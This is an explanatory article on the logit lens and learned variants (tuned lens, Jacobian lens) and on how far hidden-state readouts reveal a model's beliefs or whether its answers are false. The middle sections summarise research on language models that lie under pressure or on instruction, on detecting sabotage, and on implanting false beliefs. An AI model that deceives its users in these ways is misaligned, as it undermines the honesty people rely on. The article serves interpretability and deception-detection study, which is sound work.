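# The logit lens and the limits of reading model beliefs and factuality from tokens

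## Hidden states, vocabulary scores and what counts as a model's belief

The logit lens is a technique for looking inside a large language model partway through its computation. It converts the numbers from a middle stage into scores for words, as if the model had to answer at that point. Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* gives the example of a model that reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". The lens readings at successive depths are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Such readings can lead people to talk about what a model believes before it answers, and some researchers use them to guess whether the answer is false. How good these guesses can be depends on what the numbers are and what "belief" means.

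### From text to vocabulary scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). The seven open models analysed in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have vectors of between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

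Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the attention block adds, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward block adds after reading the result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to later layers by adding to it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. The value of the stream at one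 layer and one position is called the hidden state, or activation.

After the last layer the model has to turn the hidden state into a prediction. It starts by normalising, which puts the vector on a standard scale. Many current models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight; an older variant also subtracts the mean first. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the token's raw score, and it is large when the state points in the direction of that token's row. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

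$$z_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 87%, 12% and 1.6%.

Since every block only adds to the stream, the final logits also split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as the contributions of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block), each feed-forward block and the original token vector, each multiplied by $W_U$. The split is exact if one treats the normalisation as a fixed rescaling. A middle state is a partial version of the same sum, so it is at least reasonable to apply the final normalisation and $W_U$ to it, which is all the logit lens does. But the model applies $W_U$ only at the end, so ordinary training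 does not directly make the partial sum readable in this way.

### Probes and AUROC

The main alternative is to train a small classifier on the hidden state. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. For example, one could record the hidden states for a thousand labelled statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", fit the weights, and check whether the probe labels new statements correctly. A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but it needs labelled examples and learns only the distinction that the labels mark. The logit lens needs no labels, but it uses only the directions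 given by $W_U$.

Papers on detecting falsehood mostly report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a detector for false answers gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.5 and 0.2. It orders five of the six false–true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone who wants to act on the scores still has to choose a cut-off.

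### Four things that "belief" may cover

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on catching sabotage by language models, acknowledges that it is generally hard to establish whether a model believes something. It instead uses a list of working criteria, any one of which is sufficient. One is that the model did well on training text that it could predict well only by internalising the claim. This approach is reasonable for an experiment, but "belief" covers at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

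In the thinnest sense, a model's belief is the token it is about to produce. A vocabulary projection reads this token directly. At the last layer, the projection is the model's own computation, and at an earlier layer it gives the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. But even a perfect reading of the next token may reveal little about what the model takes to be true. For example, a model instructed to lie about the capital of Australia may well be about to produce "Sydney".

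"Belief" can also mean information that an outside observer could decode from the hidden state. Probes test for this, but their success shows less than it seems to, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe may memorise its training examples, and probes recover a fair amount even from networks with random weights. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, models were trained on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. A probe may also pick up something that merely coincides with truth in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how the accuracy of one family of truth probes fell from over 80% to 40–60% on common facts once the data included sentences with "not". The logit lens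 can also provide evidence of decodable information, but a layer where it fails to show the right answer may still contain that answer in a form another decoder could recover, as Kongmanee (2025) points out in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*.

To test the stronger claim that the model's later computation uses the information, an experimenter has to change the hidden state and measure how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the part of the state that seemed to encode its truth, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" moved. Lens readings alone can mislead. When some multilingual models translate from French to Chinese, their middle layers decode to English words. This could mean that the models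 translate by way of English, but Northeastern raises the more mundane possibility that $W_U$, trained mostly on English data, maps many different vectors onto English tokens.

In the sense closest to ordinary usage, a belief is a stable disposition to treat a statement as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for such dispositions by planting false claims in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether the model applied a claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it kept to the claim under challenge, and whether its hidden states for the claim resembled those for known truths. When they planted claims by putting persuasive text in the model's standing instructions, the model used the claims widely, and a standard linear truth probe classed most of them as true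 and the original facts as false. Yet the model often gave the claims up when a second model argued against them over four turns, or when the researchers told it to answer from first principles. Claims planted by further training on 40,000 synthetic documents mostly survived the same treatment, although blatant falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity were more fragile.

This result complicates reading beliefs from hidden states, whether with a lens or a probe, since a claim can look true in the hidden state solely because of the current prompt.

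Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that behaviour alone could reveal whether models have stable dispositions of this sort, and proposed looking for an internal representation that is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and actually in use. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since made the behavioural case look much stronger. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers well for highly capable models, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised AUROC, and considerably worse for weaker ones. So "belief" seems a useful description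 of capable models, at least where the unknown is a yes-or-no matter. But because Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from outputs, it remains unclear where in the hidden state it might be, or whether it is in any one place. They also found that it shifts as a model reasons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that role-play complicates the question further, because a model can simulate characters whose beliefs differ widely.

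### Factuality, confidence and honesty

An answer is factual if it matches the world. Confidence is how strongly the model favours the answer, for instance the probability it gives to the answer's tokens. An answer is honest if it matches what the model holds to be true, so honesty requires some notion of belief.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and factuality separately. They gave each model a reason to say something false about a fact, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They took consistent answers as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counted as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and the belief counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the record. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training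 (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A test of accuracy alone would have scored the larger models higher and missed the fall in honesty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier deception tests for the opposite error, often counting ignorance as deceit.

A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct and to whether it has the right answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) flag an answer when the model's uncertainty over possible meanings is high. They say this catches only arbitrary errors, so it can miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time. High confidence in a wrong answer also doesn't imply that the model lacked the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that three open models of 7 to 9 billion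 parameters answered correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until errors appeared. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty.

A model can give the same word the same probability whether it is lying or confidently mistaken, but its internal computation can still differ. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered falsely less than 10% of the time normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then silenced the attention heads whose removal most reduced the lying. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads silenced, false answers under the instruction to lie fell to about the model's ordinary error rate. The right answer had therefore been available to the model, and the lying depended on a small part of the network.

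When a model makes a mistake from ignorance, it has no right answer to recover. Simhi and colleagues shifted hidden states in a direction meant to make answers more accurate, which cut errors by up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it did not. Models also make confident errors despite having the knowledge, and these are hard to distinguish from lies because the model has the right answer in both cases. A detector that looks only for a suppressed right answer could flag these errors along with the lies, even though nobody told the model to lie.

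Any readout of the hidden state has to account for these distinctions, and the logit lens has only a short list of tokens with which to do so. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the unembedding matrix interacts mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for layers to store other information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, likewise reports that most of a model's internal features lie outside the part of the state that a few word-like directions can express. The amount of information lost when a vector of thousands of numbers is read as a few words does not by itself determine whether the readout can detect falsehood. A short list of tokens could discard nearly everything in the hidden state and still keep the one quantity that separates true answers from false ones, or a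 much fuller readout could miss it.

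## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into a list of tokens

To take a reading with the logit lens, a researcher picks a layer $l$ and a position in the text and follows five steps:

1. Take the hidden state $h_l$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$.
4. Apply softmax.
5. Sort the tokens by probability and keep the top few.

As a formula:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

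The procedure requires no training, which is a large part of its appeal.

The logit lens normalises the hidden state before applying $W_U$ because the model learned $W_U$ only on normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out. This fix is imperfect because training fitted the final normalisation's weights to last-layer states, not middle-layer ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) accepts this mismatch as a known limitation of the method.

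Researchers usually repeat the procedure at every layer and position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional display as a grid of layers against positions, in which each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose a model has only four tokens and hidden states of three numbers, and has just read "The Eiffel Tower is in". Its state at a middle layer is (1, 1.5, 1) and its state at a late layer is (2, 1, 1). Leaving out the normalisation, the lens gives:

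| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Middle logit | Middle probability | Late logit | Late probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, 0.01) | 2.01 | 0.19 | 4.01 | 0.67 |
| Rome | (0, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.09 |
| the | (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.31 | 3 | 0.24 |
| of | (−1, −1, 0) | −2.5 | 0.002 | −3 | 0.001 |

Rome's logit at the middle layer, for example, is 0 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3. Sorting the tokens by logit gives "Rome, the, Paris, of" at the middle layer and "Paris, the, Rome, of" at the late layer.

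The numbers show only that the model would have answered "Rome" if the layers in between had added nothing. They don't show that the model first thought of Rome and then corrected itself.

Normalisation would first divide the middle state by the root mean square of its entries, 1.19, which would lower Rome's probability from 0.50 to 0.48 without changing the order of the tokens. It would then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which can also change the order because the weights scale some coordinates more than others.

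### Why a middle state should decode to anything

In terms of a middle state and the later layers' additions, the model's final logits are:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from this expression by setting the sum to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits".

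The derivation needs a transformer that normalises a copy of the stream on its way into each block and leaves the stream itself as a plain sum, as most current models do. Some older designs normalise the stream itself after every addition, so it no longer separates neatly into what each block added. Belrose and colleagues say the lens is meant mainly for the first design.

The lens also assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls basis alignment. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so $W_U$ can be applied to any of them, but that doesn't guarantee that the coordinates mean the same thing at each layer.

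The toy model shows how this could fail. If its middle layers stored the first two coordinates in swapped order and a later layer swapped them back, the model would give the same answers as before. But the lens would read the middle state as (1.5, 1, 1) and put Paris first, at about 0.51, instead of Rome.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens in 2020, made the same point using the example of arbitrary rotations between layers, and gave two reasons why real models mostly avoid them. A layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates unchanged, so they stay the same unless the model learns to change them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours spreading a change over many layers in small steps. Both reasons suggest that the coordinates should roughly align across layers, but the lens still works badly on several later models.

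The broader idea that a residual network refines an estimate step by step is older than the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces it to work from 2017 and 2018.

### What the lens showed on GPT-2 in 2020

The original experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They mainly used the largest version, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The work explored one model on a handful of passages, and its author presented it as exploratory.

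The early guesses were mostly wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", some layers gave "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "175", it showed "million" and then a comma, where the abstract has "billion". The guesses generally progressed with depth from occasional nonsense to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though not every phase appeared every time. The model's final prediction was often near the top of the list by the middle layers.

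The speed at which the input disappeared was more surprising. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so before the first layer the lens more or less returns the token that the model has just read. After a single layer, the readout already looked more like the final output than like the input, whereas the author had expected a gradual change from input to output across the layers. The author speculated that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", turning what it reads into guesses at once.

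Part of this turned out to depend on the measure. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

which is large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. It takes different values in the two directions, and it is not a distance. After readers pointed this out, nostalgebraist measured each layer against the input instead of the output. There was still a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, which is nowhere near the top of the list but not lost in the crowd either.

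Another experiment used a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", so that the model has to supply "plasma" again. It did, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. At its first occurrence, the word had kept an unusually high rank. The author suggested that early layers may preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" had not survived in the same way in the other passage. The lens can't show where "plasma" was before the last layers. The attention blocks may have copied it late from the earlier position, or it may have been at the answer position in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. The author chose the word "lens" because the states were expected to hold information that token scores would not show.

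Later work on the same model and others supports the outline but suggests that the first guesses are often just common words, which are the most likely to be right when a state has absorbed little context. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top token through the layers of the largest GPT-2 and three newer open models on Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the newer models, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early guesses.

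Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens trained to match the model's final output. This training rewards predicting common words when a hidden state reveals little, so the lens itself may account for some of the pattern. They ran ablations on the lens to check that the results reflect what the early layers contain.

### Reading what a single block adds

Researchers also apply the lens to the output of a single attention or feed-forward block before that output joins the residual stream, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes. The formula is the same, with $a_l$ (attention) or $m_l$ (feed-forward) in place of $h_l$.

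Suppose one block of the toy model accounts for the whole change between the middle and the late state. Its output is (1, −0.5, 0). Multiplying by $W_U$ gives 2 for Paris, 0.5 for "the", −0.5 for "of" and −1 for Rome, which are the differences between the two columns of logits in the table. Applying softmax to these four values gives Paris a probability of 0.74.

The model never uses the block's output alone to choose a token, so the 74% for Paris is not the block's confidence in a prediction. If we add the same output to a state of (0, 3, 1), Rome still has the highest logit, at 5 against 2.01 for Paris. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) read both kinds of block this way in *TriLens*, and they accordingly treat the results as "readout preferences" rather than next-token predictions.

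The final normalisation also causes a problem because it rescales every vector to a standard size. A small vector pointing towards Paris and a large one in the same direction therefore produce the same list. Direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents alongside the lens, measures how much a block contributes to the final logits. It holds the normalisation fixed at the scale of the complete final state, so a large vector counts for more than a small one in the same direction.

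Reading blocks separately can reveal conflicting contributions to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes a study in which the model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Some attention heads promoted the correct name, such as "Mary", and others suppressed it. Reading the stream after both have acted shows only their net effect. The same projection works on the fixed output weights of single neurons in the feed-forward block, where the top tokens are often related words, such as "press", "news" and "media".

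According to the survey, assuming a shared coordinate system is less safe for these parts than for the whole stream. One possible reason is that some of what a block adds is used only by later blocks, not by $W_U$.

### The statistics drawn from a readout

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a full set of readouts contains about 2.4 million probabilities for a single position in the text. Because this is unwieldy, researchers reduce each layer's readout to one token or number and track it across the layers. The resulting sequence is called a lens trajectory. Several detectors of false answers take these trajectories as input.

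Six of these statistics come up repeatedly. For the toy model, with "Paris" as both the correct answer and the token that the model finally produces, they take these values (with natural logarithms):

| Statistic | Definition | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the token with the highest logit | Rome | Paris |
| Rank of a chosen token | 1 + the number of tokens with higher logits | 3 | 1 |
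| Truth margin | $z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{v \neq \text{correct}} z_v$ | −0.99 | 1.01 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$ | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Cross-entropy of the produced token | $-\ln p_{\text{produced}}$ | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | a symmetric comparison of two readouts | 0.15 from the late layer | 0.15 from the middle layer |

The top token is the easiest to read but discards the most information, including its margin over the other tokens and which tokens ranked next. Lincroft and colleagues give an example where a lower-ranked token mattered. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third in the layer-20 state at the word "Tower". When they copied that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", which someone looking only at the top token would have missed.

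People can also read too much into top tokens. At a workshop Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy graduate students, one student tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate readouts ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is suggestive, but the student was unsure how to draw any general conclusion about the model from such a finding, and one prompt is very little evidence.

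Tracking the rank of a chosen token avoids relying only on the top-ranked token. However, the researcher must choose the token beforehand, and ranks don't show whether the second token scored slightly or far below the first. Gupta and colleagues used this method to separate two stages in answering multiple-choice questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the valid answer letters rose to the top ranks during the first half of the network, and their order kept changing after that. A test that didn't use a lens was consistent with this. The researchers copied in a hidden state from a sentiment classification task. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one.

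*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the truth margin as the correct token's logit minus that of its best rival. The margin is positive when the correct token has the higher logit, but it leaves out every other token. It also doesn't show when the best rival changes between layers. In the toy model, the rival is "Rome" at the middle layer and "the" at the late one, so the margin partly measures how strongly the model predicts that a city name comes next.

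Computing the truth margin requires an answer key, and a single token has to represent the answer. For open-ended questions, Mann and colleagues use the first content token of the reference answer. If several answers are accepted, they use the one that gives the largest margin. Any answer that begins with the same token then counts as correct. For example, if the tokenizer splits "New York" after "New", the margin cannot distinguish it from "New Delhi".

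They computed the margin in three models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5, the correct token barely separated from its rivals in the first half of the 32 layers and began to pull ahead around layer 21. In PaliGemma, the margin peaked at layer 14 of 18 and then partly fell back. The depth at which a right answer emerges evidently varies between models. The sizes of the margins are harder to compare, because each model has its own scale of logits.

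Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. It can be calculated without an answer key or a chosen token, but it doesn't show which tokens are likely. If the late layer in the toy model had given 0.67 to Rome and 0.09 to Paris, its entropy would still have been 0.83.

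In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy changes from layer to layer in step with the number of candidate tokens, which they defined as the fewest top tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four small Llama and Gemma models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of change was between 0.74 and 0.88, so entropy is a decent stand-in for that count. However, it is not a good measure of whether the model's top prediction will stay the same in later layers. In the GPT models they examined, entropy started high and fell gradually, whereas in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell again near the end. A sharply peaked readout from an early Llama layer is therefore often temporary, and an entropy threshold that works for one family of models may be useless for another.

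The cross-entropy of the produced token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a layer's readout gives to the token the model eventually outputs. For an answer of several tokens, one can average it over them. It shows how early and how steadily the readouts converge on the output. It requires no answer key because the model supplies the token, but for the same reason it doesn't measure truth, and it falls in the same way when the layers converge on a wrong answer. It also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread, so a layer with one strong alternative token and a layer with a thousand weak ones can have the same cross-entropy.

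The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two readouts $p$ and $q$, usually from different layers, by measuring each against their average $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, unlike the measure that complicated the GPT-2 results. It ranges from 0 for identical readouts to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for readouts that share no tokens. The value of 0.15 in the toy model means that a moderate amount of probability moved between the layers, but it doesn't show that the probability moved from Rome to Paris, the right answer. The value would be the same if the layers were reversed and the probability moved from Paris to Rome. Yang and colleagues also compute the divergence within a single layer, between the readouts of its attention block and its feed-forward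 block, to measure how much the two differ.

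## Why middle layers are misread, and how learned lenses correct it

All of these statistics depend on a sensible readout, which the logit lens doesn't give on several models released after GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and that passing the middle state through the model's last layer before decoding only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on one test passage, even this extended version showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They found a different failure in two other small open models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

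These models are now old, but Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes, drift and bias, that can affect any model.

### Drift and bias

Representational drift means that the same feature lies along different directions at different depths. The toy model with its first two coordinates swapped was an abrupt example. To look for drift in a real model, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the final layer often differed sharply from those just before it.

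A few coordinates with enormous variance can distort comparisons of covariance between layers. Two of them appeared at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them, after which the drift looked smooth. If the final normalisation and $W_U$ depend on such outliers, their absence from an early state can also be enough to spoil the readout. Differences in covariance are only indirect evidence of drift, since two layers could use the same directions but hold different information.

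Bias means that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged a layer's readouts over many texts and positions to get each token's average probability, $q_l(v)$. They averaged the model's final output in the same way to get $p(v)$. If "the" averages 5% probability in the final output but 1% at layer 12, the lens is biased against it at that layer. The total bias is the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

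One source of bias is that the logit lens treats what the later layers add as zero, though it may be far from zero on average. Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (1, −0.5, 0) to every middle state. The lens at the middle layer then always puts the logit of "Paris" 2 too low and that of "Rome" 1 too high.

Belrose and colleagues conclude from the logit lens's bias that its trajectory across layers can't be read as belief updating in response to evidence. A rational agent can't expect its own beliefs to move in a known direction. If you know that tomorrow you will think rain more likely, you should think it more likely already. If a biased lens's readouts were an agent's beliefs, a gambler who knew the bias could make money on average by betting on the tokens the lens underrates, without knowing anything about the text. In the toy model, the layer that moves the readout from "Rome"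 to "Paris" adds the same vector to every state, so the move isn't a response to the text, even though it looks like a correction.

The argument rules out one interpretation of the readouts but leaves open whether the model has beliefs. Removing the bias wouldn't be enough to turn the readouts into beliefs, because a lens can have the right averages and still be wrong about each text.

### The tuned lens

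Belrose and colleagues corrected the two problems one at a time. Against bias, they replaced the zero with a learned vector $b_l$, which stands for what the later layers add on average. Against drift, they multiplied the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_l$, which translates the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

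Training starts from $A_l = I$ (the identity matrix, which changes nothing) and $b_l = 0$, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. It then adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the divergence from the model's final output $p_L$, averaged over ordinary text, while the model itself stays fixed:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_L\,\|\,\mathrm{tuned}_l(h_l)\big)\big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't push it to learn facts the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and could fit the lenses for all layers of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

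"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" evaluates the lens mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy on the true next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the lens is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it was far less biased. It also produced readable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Lower perplexity is expected because the tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's output, so an experiment on Pythia 410M is more informative. The researchers identified the directions in the layer-18 hidden state that most influenced the lens, then erased them from the model's hidden state. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation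 of 0.89.

The tuned lens also gave better evidence of drift. A translator trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but its performance dropped more as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the drop in performance).

Whether the correction helps depends on the purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a tuned lens raised the readability of geography answers at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. But the paper also used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the output. The logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of the five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. The paper attributes this to the added vector's path to the output,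 which runs through the model's own normalisation and $W_U$ with no learned correction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that a tuned lens restricted to rescaling and shifting each coordinate made readouts slightly less readable on four of six models. That restricted lens couldn't have undone even the swap in the toy model, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

A more basic worry is that a lens trained to match the final output will show that output regardless of what the model computes at that layer. In the toy model, training would find $b = (1, -0.5, 0)$. The lens would then read "Paris" at 0.67 in the middle layer, as in the late layer, and "Rome" would no longer rank first at any layer.

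The tuned lens doesn't always imitate the final output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read sequences from an artificial random process with known next-token probabilities. Tuned-lens readouts from early-to-middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the final output was. The lens had never been given those probabilities, so the better prediction must have been present in the hidden states, and later layers moved the output away from it. But imitating the output is still a handicap when the lens is used to find which intermediate step a model has reached.

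### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a different correction in July 2026. It starts from the effect of a small change. If one adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$, the final-layer state at the same or a later position $t'$ moves by approximately

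$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every coordinate of the final state with respect to every coordinate of the earlier one. For the same position, its form follows from the residual sum. The final state is $h_l$ plus whatever the later layers add, so

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{l,t}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{l,t}}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L}(a_k + m_k)$$

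The second term describes how the later layers respond to the change. There is no $I$ for positions after $t$, because the change can reach them only through attention.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general tendency of a state to make the model say a word with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts, positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

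$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this one matrix to every hidden state at the layer and then decodes as usual:

$$\mathrm{J\text{-}lens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

Setting $J_l = I$ gives the logit lens, which in effect assumes that the later layers' outputs don't depend on the state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the two lenses agree at the last layer, because no layers come after it and so $J_L = I$.

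The toy model shows how the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. In the version with swapped coordinates, the logit lens misreads the middle state (1.5, 1, 1) as "Paris". Suppose the later layers swap the coordinates back and then add (1, −0.5, 0) to every state. The tuned lens learns both the swap and the addition, so it gives the late state (2, 1, 1), which also decodes to "Paris". The derivative of a constant is zero, so $J_l$ contains only the swap. The J-lens therefore corrects for drift but not for the constant part of the bias, and it gives (1, 1.5, 1), which decodes to "Rome".

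Gurnee and colleagues fitted their standard lens on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivatives of the next-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

### Why regression can skip ahead

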